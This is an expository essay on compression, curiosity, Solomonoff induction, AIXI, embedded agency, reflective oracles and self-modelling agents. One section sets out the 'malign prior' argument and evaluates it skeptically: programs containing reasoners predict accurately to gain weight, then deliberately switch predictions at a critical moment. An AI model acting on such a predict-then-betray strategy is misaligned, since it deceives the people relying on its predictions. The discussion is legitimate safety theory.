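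Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 camera images of a bouncing ball at 100 bits each. If its compressor learns the law of motion and then needs only 20 bits per image, it saves 80,000 bits. If the law takes 2,000 bits to write down, the reward is 78,000 bits. Once the compressor has fully learned the law, the ball yields no further reward and the agent loses interest.

A dark room soon becomes boring because every image is the same, and the compressor learns almost at once to encode them as briefly as it can. White noise is also boring, because the compressor can't learn to shorten it, and each image takes 100 bits both before and after learning. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions would stay in the dark room. Rewarding it for surprise instead would make it stare at the noise, a failure researchers call the noisy TV problem.

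As in any two-part code, the compressor's own length has to count, or an agent could earn a reward by memorising white noise.

Compression progress in this sense requires a compressor with limited computing power. An ideal one would already have the shortest description of its history and could never improve it by thinking longer. Schmidhuber grants that a universal agent such as AIXI would discover for itself when curiosity is useful, but he argues for building curiosity in because this saves computing time. He assumes that understanding the past better can only help with later tasks, and acknowledges that this assumption ignores cases where curiosity is dangerous.

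### Predicting what will be interesting

An agent can measure compression progress only after its compressor has done the work, but it has to decide beforehand what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. The slides for the conference version, *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026), define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement".

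As a compressor spends more time on a string, the length of the shortest description it has found stays level for long stretches and drops whenever it discovers a regularity. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the best predictor of another drop is the time since the last one, which they call the stagnation length. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. They measure time on a scale where t bits stands for the longest that any t-bit program can run before halting. After a stagnation of s bits, the probability of another drop is about 2^(-s), up to a factor that grows like some power of the string's length.

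Expected progress also depends on where the strings come from. If at most 100 bits remain to be saved, another drop is about 99 times as likely for the output of random programs as for randomly typed strings, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, which gives little weight to anything slow to compute, expected progress is close to zero.

These results are of limited practical use. For a string of 1,000 bits, the unspecified factor could be a million, which would make the formula uninformative until the stagnation exceeds about 20 bits. No program can calculate the time scale, and most of the running times on it are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain size in three simple computing systems, for at most 100,000 steps each. The largest set had about 2.3 billion programs. The average remaining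 progress again shrank as the stagnation grew, though the speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in theory.

The experiments support the advice to return to whatever yielded progress most recently, at least for the output of small programs. They did not include an agent that chooses what to study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the whole record of progress matters more for subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to reveal further regularities.

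### Where the goal comes from

Putting a minus sign in front of the rewards in the square bracket of AIXI's formula makes the agent seek out everything it used to avoid. This doesn't change W, which contains everything the agent has learned about its environment. The same compressed model of the world can therefore serve opposite goals equally well.

Minimising surprise isn't a sensible goal either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the standard objection that an agent with this aim would seek out a dark, quiet room. One answer is to measure surprise against a fixed goal distribution instead of the agent's own predictions. If the goal distribution gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1, the surprise is 0.152 bits when the agent is fed and 3.32 bits when it is hungry. A hungry agent in a dark room then keeps getting the higher surprise, however well it predicts its hunger. But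 someone has to choose the distribution, and any bounded measure of how good the observations are can be written in this form, so choosing the distribution is another way of specifying a reward. The other standard answer adds a term for the information the agent expects to gain, which is close to Schmidhuber's curiosity.

Curiosity gives a compressor a goal, but that goal may not be what anyone else wants from it. Schmidhuber accepts that the real purpose of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he adds the reward for compression progress to the external reward.

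Ortega's agent takes its goals from demonstrations and instructions in the data, and it can learn to maximise a reward if the data show that pattern. Someone must still have put a purpose into the data. Ortega points out that two hypotheses can agree on every observation so far but prescribe different actions. Better compression of the same observations then can't show which action is right.

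## What a short description of experience contains

An agent's observations contain a great deal of information about the world around it, though they can't determine what it should want. An ideal compressor would look for the shortest program that prints the agent's whole stream of sensory inputs. Nobody can compute that program for a real agent, but we can work out roughly what it would have to contain.

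### A world and a rule for finding the observer

The usual answer is that the program has two parts. The first simulates a world from its laws and starting state. The second, a locating rule, picks out this observer's inputs from everything that happens in the simulation and prints them in order. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comment by Wei Dai that breaks the length of such a program into three terms:

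K(laws) + K(starting state, given the laws) + K(locating rule, given both).

Suppose the laws and starting state take 500 bits, the locating rule takes 300, and the agent has received a billion bits of raw input. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the world is deterministic, an 800-bit program can reproduce all the input, and Solomonoff induction's total log loss is at most about 800 bits. If the input also contains ten million bits of pure sensor noise, the description grows to 10,000,800 bits, 800 of which specify the laws, starting state and locating rule.

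A short program for a world gives a short description of a stream of experience only if the rule for locating the stream in that world is also short. For example, the counting sequence that LZ78 failed to compress has a very short program and contains every possible billion-bit stream. But writing down the position where a typical stream begins takes about a billion bits, so the full description is about as long as the stream itself.

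The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so coordinates for one cubic metre take about 268 bits, which is a rough check on the invented figure of 300. A real rule would also have to specify the time, identify which signals in that cubic metre count as inputs, and define how to turn them into bits. It might save some bits by using landmarks instead of coordinates.

The program could also simulate less. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) compares several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates only the person and the immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The person is easiest to find in the smallest simulation, but that simulation needs the longest description of its starting state, because no simple formula gives all the details of a brain and a room. The early universe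 may have been much simpler. Since Solomonoff induction ignores running time, Xu thinks the program for the whole universe may be the shortest, even though finding the typing in that simulation would be very complicated.

### A viewpoint without a self

The laws and the starting state describe the world in the third person, without singling out any observer. The locating rule adds a first-person viewpoint by making the program print what arrives at one particular place. This viewpoint is not yet a self-model, because a program for a security camera's footage also needs a locating rule, and the camera has no self to represent.

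Suppose two robots in a warehouse receive their only input from the same ceiling camera. One program describes both robots' experience equally well. The program may simulate both robots accurately, down to their processors, but nothing in it marks either simulated robot as the system using the program to predict.

The programs in AIXI's mixture also read the agent's actions, so they need a second rule for where those actions enter the world. If the commands turn the wheels of the left-hand robot, a good program has to connect them to those wheels, not the other robot's. This rule singles out a body, which is a first piece of a self-model. But the program receives the commands from outside the simulated world, so it does not need to represent the process that chose them.

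### Starting from the observer

In this account the world comes first, and the observer's stream is a small part of it. The physicist Markus Müller (2026) reverses this order in *Algorithmic Idealism*. He starts with the "self state", the pattern that completely characterises an observer at one moment, and a law for how it changes. In the simplest version, called the bit model, a self state is a string of bits, and each step adds one more. Solomonoff induction gives the probability that the new bit is a 1. Usually this probability is a prediction about a stream that something else generates, but Müller treats it as a law of nature that determines what the observer is likely to experience next.

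The appearance of an external world then follows from a theorem that Müller calls inverse Solomonoff induction. For every computable environment μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(-K(μ)). The mixture form of the universal prior suggests why, since drawing a stream from a mixture is equivalent to drawing a hypothesis according to its weight and generating the stream from it. The ordinary convergence theorem then applies.

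The guaranteed probability is 2^(-800) for an 800-bit environment and 2^100 times higher for a 700-bit one. Müller concludes that observers should not be surprised to find themselves in a world with simple laws. The locating rule applies here too. Because a single program generates the stream, the observer's place in the world must also be simple, as Müller points out in a note. However, the guaranteed probabilities for all computable environments add up to less than 1, so the theorem does not rule out streams that never settle into any computable world.

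The two accounts agree about ordinary experience but not about some exotic cases, such as Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in random fluctuations of matter, with false memories. Some models of the universe contain far more of them than of ordinary brains, and if you count copies, you should expect to be one. On Müller's account, what happens next depends only on the regularities in the self state, not on the number of copies, so someone with memories of an orderly past will probably have an orderly future.

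Observers in the bit model never forget anything, which is an obvious flaw. Müller is still working on a version that allows forgetting. The theory also accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine, which avoids having to choose one but leaves many short-run probabilities undetermined. Ordinary experiments can't decide between the two accounts, because both lead to the same physics wherever people can share and compare results.

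A self state need not include a self-model. Müller allows the contents of a hard disc, or a coarse description of the whole Earth, to count as a self state.

### Reasoners inside the prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the short programs in the universal prior contain intelligent beings who could manipulate its predictions. Xu's version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

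1. A short program can simulate a universe for as long as intelligent life needs to evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and realise that their universe therefore has some weight in the universal prior.
3. They work out where other civilisations use the prior to make important decisions. They also work out which places in their own universe a short locating rule would read, and make those places display accurate predictions of the other civilisation's data.
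4. Once their program has gained weight by predicting well, they change the predictions at a moment that matters to them.

To have much influence, the inhabitants' program must be about as short as the honest description of the data. Suppose the honest program takes 800 bits, as before, while the inhabitants' universe takes 400 and the rule for reading out their predictions takes 380. Their program then has about a million times the weight of the honest one, and both programs fit all the data received before the change. Their program can be shorter because the inhabitants find the agent's sensors by their own reasoning, so it doesn't have to contain a rule for locating the sensors.

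Solomonoff induction's total loss still can't exceed about 800 bits, but one bad prediction at a critical moment could be enough.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch follows from the inhabitants' plans and needs no code of its own. It is harder to explain how the inhabitants could know which places to control, since nothing they observe reveals where the program reads its output, but they could use many likely places at once. Xu also reports Christiano's reply that the program that never switches has a similar difficulty, because one person's typing is an odd thing to read out of a universe. The inhabitants' program only has to be simple compared with others that predict equally well.

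The amount of computation is another obstacle, since the inhabitants would have to simulate other universes in detail and might have better uses for their computers. An agent that used the exact universal prior would also be uncomputable, so no program could simulate its world exactly. Wyeth adds that several such civilisations might need to coordinate, which would be difficult because they couldn't compute the universal prior and so might struggle to reason about one another. Each important moment that passes without interference also lowers the weight of the programs that predicted interference then.

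Wyeth used to reject the argument but now takes it more seriously, because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data reach a computer. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. The locating rule in an honest program therefore needs bits to specify sensors attached to something that thinks. A program for a universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers can leave out much of that specification. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

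The dispute depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody can write. Xu's 1,000 bytes would already be ten times the length of the honest program in the invented example, and they cover little of what a program would need to aim at one particular decision. The argument shows that accuracy so far doesn't guarantee a harmless source, but it gives no good reason to think harmful programs would dominate.

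It also depends on unlimited running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because it takes too long to compute. The search might instead select a fast general-purpose predictor, possibly one with goals of its own.

### What competent agents must encode

Real agents can't simulate a universe, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model and can't rely on habits alone.

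The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent acts deterministically, and its chance of achieving any goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

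The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot will push it 100 times. The robot first raises one arm to choose its goal. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot raises its right arm when k is 20 and its left arm when k is 95. It switches arms near k = 70, so an observer can infer the probability without any access to the robot's internals.

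If P is the true probability of some transition between states, the error of the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is 0.068. With 10,001 subgoals, the limit falls to 0.007, and it would be only 0.02 even for an agent with a failure rate of 90%. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, the limit for n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about how often the event happens.

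The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the state immediately after its first action, even optimal choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

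*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and requires competence at fewer goals. For random agents the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose which arm to raise gets at least half the best possible success rate on the door task without knowing anything about the door. With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10%, the error for P = 0.7 is at most about 0.07.

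Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, but it would compress the environment very poorly. In their original setting, the agent sees the complete state, so it doesn't need a locating rule. The theorem therefore shows that general competence requires information about how the world works, but it doesn't show that the agent stores this information compactly or represents itself.

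### Good predictions without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has also found the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

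They then trained it further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. A network whose knowledge was organised around Newton's laws should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions on each of five random samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

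The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer because a planet's positions alone give little information about the size of the force on it. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. This could explain some of the strange formulas. It is a less convincing explanation for the poor results on our own solar system, where the transformer had been given examples of the true forces on the same planets.

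Vafa and colleagues also apply the method to simpler worlds. They retrain a network many times on small sets of invented labels that depend only on the true state, then check how it labels new sequences. Two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same label, and the network is scored on this from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer trained on moves along a line of five positions scored 0.48 and an LSTM scored 0.78, although both always predicted legal moves.

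In the board game Othello, the networks' predicted moves were legal about 90% of the time, but training made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The trained transformer scored 0.62 on this, and an untrained one scored 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong and still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept what it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the other detail.

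These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't apply to the transformer because it was not competent at a wide range of tasks. The transformer also had a world model in their sense, since it could predict the next state very accurately. It lacked the short law that yields both the orbits and the forces. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 1.7 billion bits, while a program that simulates Newtonian orbits needs a few thousand. Training rewarded only the prediction of positions, so a large collection of special-purpose rules could score almost as well as the law. The experiment covers one small network trained on orbits alone, and a larger model trained on many subjects would be under more pressure to find laws that they share.

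## Whether an inductor can model itself

An agent's own computer affects what the agent observes, for example by warming the room, moving the agent's arm or appearing in a mirror. A complete world model would have to include that computer. Solomonoff induction can't model itself in this way, because each of its hypotheses is something a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and no program can do either for Solomonoff induction's own predictions.

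Suppose a lamp is wired to a Solomonoff inductor so that it stays off whenever the inductor gives "on" a probability above 1/2, and turns on otherwise. This applies Putnam's argument to the ideal inductor itself. The inductor loses at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss is infinite, which means no program can print the lamp's sequence. But "fair coin" is one of the inductor's hypotheses, so its total loss over a million steps is at most a million bits plus a constant. In effect, the inductor treats the lamp as a coin toss, even though the lamp follows a one-line rule.

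*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the universal mixture can be approximated from below, so it belongs to the class of semi-measures it averages over and in that sense contains itself. As a hypothesis, however, the mixture describes the data as the output of a random program. It doesn't describe a machine that works out the mixture's predictions and acts on them. AIXI is even harder to compute than its predictor, so a world that contains a second AIXI is also missing from AIXI's hypotheses.

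The regret bound still holds here, since it applies to any data, but other guarantees don't. In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain that if the true environment is not on the list of hypotheses, the hypotheses' weights can oscillate forever, and estimates of hidden causes may be bad. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true environment is on the list.

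### The same gap in bounded predictors

A predictor that limits the length and running time of its programs is computable but too slow to be one of the programs it considers. According to the discussion under the post *World-models containing self-models*, this makes self-modelling difficult. If each program is limited to l bits and t steps, a hypothesis has only t steps to predict an agent that takes about 2^l × t steps.

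With programs of l = 20 bits and a limit of t = 1,000 steps for each hypothesis, the agent takes about 1.05 billion steps. Raising t to about 1.05 billion would give a hypothesis enough time to simulate the old agent, but the new agent would take about 10^15 steps. The agent always does 2^l times as much work as any of its hypotheses, and allowing longer programs increases that ratio.

Length is a smaller obstacle. The code for running every short program in turn is fairly short, and a standard construction lets a program get a complete copy of its own source code. MIRI's essay describes the difficulty as "An agent can't fit inside its own head", since a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent. The source code can fit, but the agent doesn't have enough time to work out everything the code will do.

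### An agent outside the world

Some critics object to AIXI treating itself as separate from the world, as Descartes treated mind as separate from matter, more than to its incomputability. They argue that a faster computer would not fix this. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change the player.

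*World-models containing self-models* gives an example of how this can hurt an ordinary learning agent. One action gives a moderately large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, normal actions earn 1 point each, and this trap earns 5 points and then nothing. The agent has learned a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It plans as if it could choose freely at every later step, so it values the trap at 5 + 9 = 14 points and normal play at 10. It therefore takes the trap in every episode and earns 5 points instead of 10.

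More experience doesn't help, because the model never predicts actions. It learns that doing nothing earns no reward, but it can't learn that the trap leads to doing nothing. AIXI's formula doesn't predict the agent's actions either, because it takes the max over them at each later step.

Damage to the agent's computer raises the same problem. Suppose radiation might corrupt the memory that holds AIXI's program, and installing a shield would reduce its reward by 1 point. The formula assumes that later choices will be ideal whether or not the memory is intact, so protecting the memory adds nothing to the expected reward and AIXI doesn't install the shield.

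Defenders can reply that AIXI's hypotheses cover more of this than the critics allow. A program that simulates the robot's body can predict that, once an anvil falls on it, the images will be black and the reward zero from then on, whatever commands arrive. An agent that had seen anvils crush other robots could learn to avoid them. The programs in the unnormalised universal prior that stop producing output could even represent death, although an agent that is still running has never observed its own input stop, and a program that stops at the right moment usually needs extra bits to specify when.

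I find this reply convincing for anything that changes what the commands do.

AIXI's programs take the agent's commands as given, so they don't cover changes to the way the agent chooses those commands. Engineers could connect the agent's output to its own program memory and let it repair itself, but after the first rewrite the machine may no longer be running AIXI, in which case the theorems about AIXI wouldn't apply.

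*World-models containing self-models* proposes a simpler fix. The agent learns a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so implicitly predicts the agent's own choices. To evaluate an action, the agent uses the original model for the first step and the new one for the rest. The new model learns to predict that a frozen agent stays frozen, so the trap's value drops to 5 and the agent stops choosing it. The post tentatively concludes that computable agents can learn approximate models of themselves in this way, along with the rest of the world.

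A commenter objects that the new model averages over the agent's behaviour without reasoning about it. If a line in the agent's code will make the agent freeze at step 1,000,000, no earlier experience reveals this. An integrated world model could predict the freeze by examining the code, whereas the learned model has no data about it until it happens.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

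### Reflective oracles

The most developed repair keeps the Bayesian mixture and changes the machines that serve as hypotheses. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can determine which programs halt, but not which programs halt when they have access to that same oracle. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, so the hierarchy of oracles is endless. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that use the same oracle.

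Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the definition for machines that toss coins and output a 0 or a 1. A query names a machine T, an input and a threshold p. The oracle must return:

- 1, if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p;
- 0, if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p;
- either value, at random if necessary, in every other case.

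The last line of the definition avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return 0 every time, which would make 1 − q equal to 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and in that case the definition permits a random answer. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives q = 0.3, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

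The oracle also handles machines that may never halt. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.65, outputs 0 with probability 0.04, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 for thresholds below 0.65 and 0 for thresholds above 0.96, but it can return either in between. In effect, it divides the missing 0.31 between the two outputs, which turns a semi-measure into a proper probability measure.

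An agent can predict a machine by searching for the threshold at which the answers to its queries change. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow the probability to within about 0.001. The agent doesn't have to run the machine, which may itself be an agent making the same kind of query about the first agent.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first k queries, runs the machines in those queries for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. As k grows, the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the version of AIXI built on such an oracle is easier to approximate than AIXI has so far proved to be, even though it models itself.

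### Agents that predict one another

Reflective oracles came out of a problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual strategies. They called this weight a grain of truth. The players then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

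The condition is hard to meet. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is a strategy of the same kind, so the players can predict each other. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the set they consider. Adding that response changes their beliefs, which can change the best response again.

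Leike and colleagues solve this by listing every environment that a coin-tossing machine with a reflective oracle can produce. The list includes all computable environments, the Bayesian mixture over the list, and environments that contain other agents using such a mixture. These machines can also compute the agents' best actions. To choose between two actions worth 0.6 and 0.4, an agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. It does, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes the better action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which produces the mixed strategies of game theory.

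A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the players don't know the game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which, as with the earlier ones, each player expects zero reward forever if it deviates from a set pattern. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and never learns that it could win them all. Thompson sampling solves this problem too. If every player uses it, the probability that a player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1, even if the players don't initially know that anyone else exists.

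Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct and extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They note that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also question whether real players could share a reflective oracle. The proofs need every player to use the same oracle, but there are many, and they can distribute missing probability differently. The assumption is more natural for an agent that predicts itself, because a single agent can use one oracle to model both itself and the world.

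### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), developed an agent that relies on such a self-model. Self-AIXI keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments, which it updates on its observations, and another over policies, which it updates on its own actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history. At each step, Self-AIXI takes

the action a with the highest expected reward if it takes a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts.

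AIXI searches through whole plans, while Self-AIXI optimises only the next action. Self-AIXI's method is similar to the fix for the trap, but it uses Bayesian mixtures instead of learned models. As Self-AIXI observes its own better actions, its self-model learns to predict them, and the next improvement builds on that updated model.

The earlier example with two levers shows how much Self-AIXI's choice depends on its self-model. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever either always pays 1, with probability 0.2, or always pays nothing. With ten steps left, AIXI tries the right lever first, for an expected total of 5.6. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that if it starts on the left it will stay there, for a total of 5. Suppose it also predicts that if it tries the right lever, it will use the better lever afterwards with probability s, and otherwise pull levers at random. Trying the right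 lever is then worth 3.35 + 2.25s, which is more than 5 only if s is above about 73%.

With a lower s, Self-AIXI stays on the left. It would in fact have used the better lever, since it always picks the best next action, but it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time, under three main assumptions. The true environment must be on the list of environments, and Self-AIXI's own policy must be on the list of policies. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall from optimal play is not much larger after actions it avoids than after those it takes. The ratio of the first shortfall to the second must be less than 1/γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each later step. For γ = 0.99, the first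 can be at most about 1% larger than the second.

In the proof, the self-model's predictions approach the agent's actual behaviour because the policy is on the list. The gain from optimising one more action therefore shrinks towards zero. Under the third assumption, a policy that no single action can improve much is close to optimal. For instance, if the expected gain is at most 0.001, γ is 0.9 and the permitted ratio is 1.05, the expected shortfall is at most about 0.018.

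Catt and colleagues did not construct a list of policies that contains Self-AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the third assumption holds outside exotic cases, while Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has proved it for any pair of lists. The lever example suggests that the assumption deserves more attention, because a self-model gets no direct evidence about situations the agent avoids.

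Catt and colleagues also compared small approximations of the two agents that used context tree weighting for prediction. The self-predicting version did better in three of five environments and equally well in the other two.

### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI models itself and the world with two separate mixtures, so it can't learn anything about its surroundings from learning about its own policy, even if they contain an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google, replaces the two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis is a universe, a process that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, and the agent uses both to update the universes' weights.

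Suppose the agent's policy takes 500 bits to describe, and its environment consists of a copy of the agent and 300 bits of other things. Describing the policy and environment separately takes 500 + 800 = 1,300 bits. A joint description can state the policy once and use it twice, so it takes little more than 800 bits. The paper calls the saving, here almost 500 bits, the degree of structural similarity. This saving lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction loss by the same amount, though the actual loss may fall by less. On average over universes drawn from the prior, the joint mixture predicts at least as well as the separate ones. The Google team also proves that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions.

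This changes how similar agents treat each other. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If an agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always worth 1 point more than cooperating. But an agent may instead treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's. If it gives probability r to the other player making the same choice, it expects 2r points from cooperating and 3 − 2r from defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 75%. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

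Decision theorists call the first kind of reasoning causal and the second evidential. The evidential agent makes the update that Ortega's rule forbids, but here its action is evidence about what the other copy will do, because both run the same code and so choose alike. In the frog example, the guess had no such connection to the prize. The predictor there went wrong because all its hypotheses described an expert who knew the answer, not a guesser.

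A convergence theorem shows that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's actual policy, its predictions of both actions and observations converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This condition is demanding because the true universe depends on the agent's own prior. Changing the weights can change the agent's behaviour, and with it the universe that has to be on the list. The Google team meets the condition by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs on its own list can use.

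In repeated games, agents that meet the condition approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to everyone else's. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent might cooperate forever with a player who would have cooperated regardless, because it expects that player to match any defection. All its predictions about what happens are correct, but it earns 2 points per round when it could earn 3. The agents converge to an equilibrium that is also optimal given their true similarities only under further conditions.

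If the new agent's prior treats the agent and its environment as independent, it acts exactly like a conventional agent. Everything distinctive about it therefore comes from the prior, which must favour similarities that really exist. A bounded agent has to detect those similarities without an oracle.

### A small model of a large computation

All these repairs assume unlimited computing power. An agent with a reflective oracle can look up the probabilities of another agent's actions, no matter how much computation produced them. The commenter on *World-models containing self-models* points out that this doesn't explain how a weak agent could reason about a smarter one. The author replies that a self-model only has to predict an agent as smart as itself. But a hypothesis that runs for 1,000 steps still has to make useful predictions about a computation that takes a billion, and the two eventually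 agree that this is the root of the problem.

An agent can sometimes easily predict a feature of a large computation without running it. The product of two 100-digit numbers is even if either number ends in an even digit, so checking the two last digits is enough to tell whether the product is even. An agent can also learn from experience that it usually turns left at a junction, without working through the calculation that makes it do so. But there is no general theory of which features of a large computation a small one can predict, or of how confident the agent should be in those predictions.

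Bayesian updating assumes that each hypothesis comes with its predictions already worked out. But an agent might know the true laws of physics and its own source code and still be unable to calculate what follows from them, a problem called logical uncertainty. MIRI's essay describes the obvious remedy of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating whenever the agent proves one. However, no computable assignment is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, and the resulting beliefs can swing back and forth without settling. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and others, requires only that the agent's beliefs hold up against betting strategies that are quick to compute. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt.

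Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computation the one serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. This assumption leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself, since a bounded agent that designs a more powerful successor has to judge a program it lacks the computing power to run.

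## Why compression might produce a self-model

Even a rough self-model can save more bits than it takes to write down, so several writers have argued that good compressors will tend to form one.

### A symbol for the agent

Schmidhuber made the best-known argument in two paragraphs of the 2008 paper that proposed rewarding compression progress. A compressor creates short internal codes for things that recur. The sun comes up every day, for example, so a reusable symbol for daylight takes fewer bits than storing the raw images each time. The agent takes part in all its actions and sensory inputs, so an efficient record of its history should contain a symbol for the agent too. In a neural network, the symbol might be a pattern of activity. Schmidhuber suggests one could call the agent "self-aware" or "conscious" whenever this symbol is in active use.

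The passage doesn't calculate any savings, and the fact that something appears in all the data is a weaker reason to give it a symbol than it seems. If a speck on a robot's lens darkens the same pixel in every image, the shortest code needs to record this only once. Savings come from symbols for things that vary and help predict other things, such as the position of the robot's arm, which affects many of its images, and the charge in its battery, which affects how fast its wheels turn. A compressor could have a separate symbol for each of these without anything that groups them together as "the agent".

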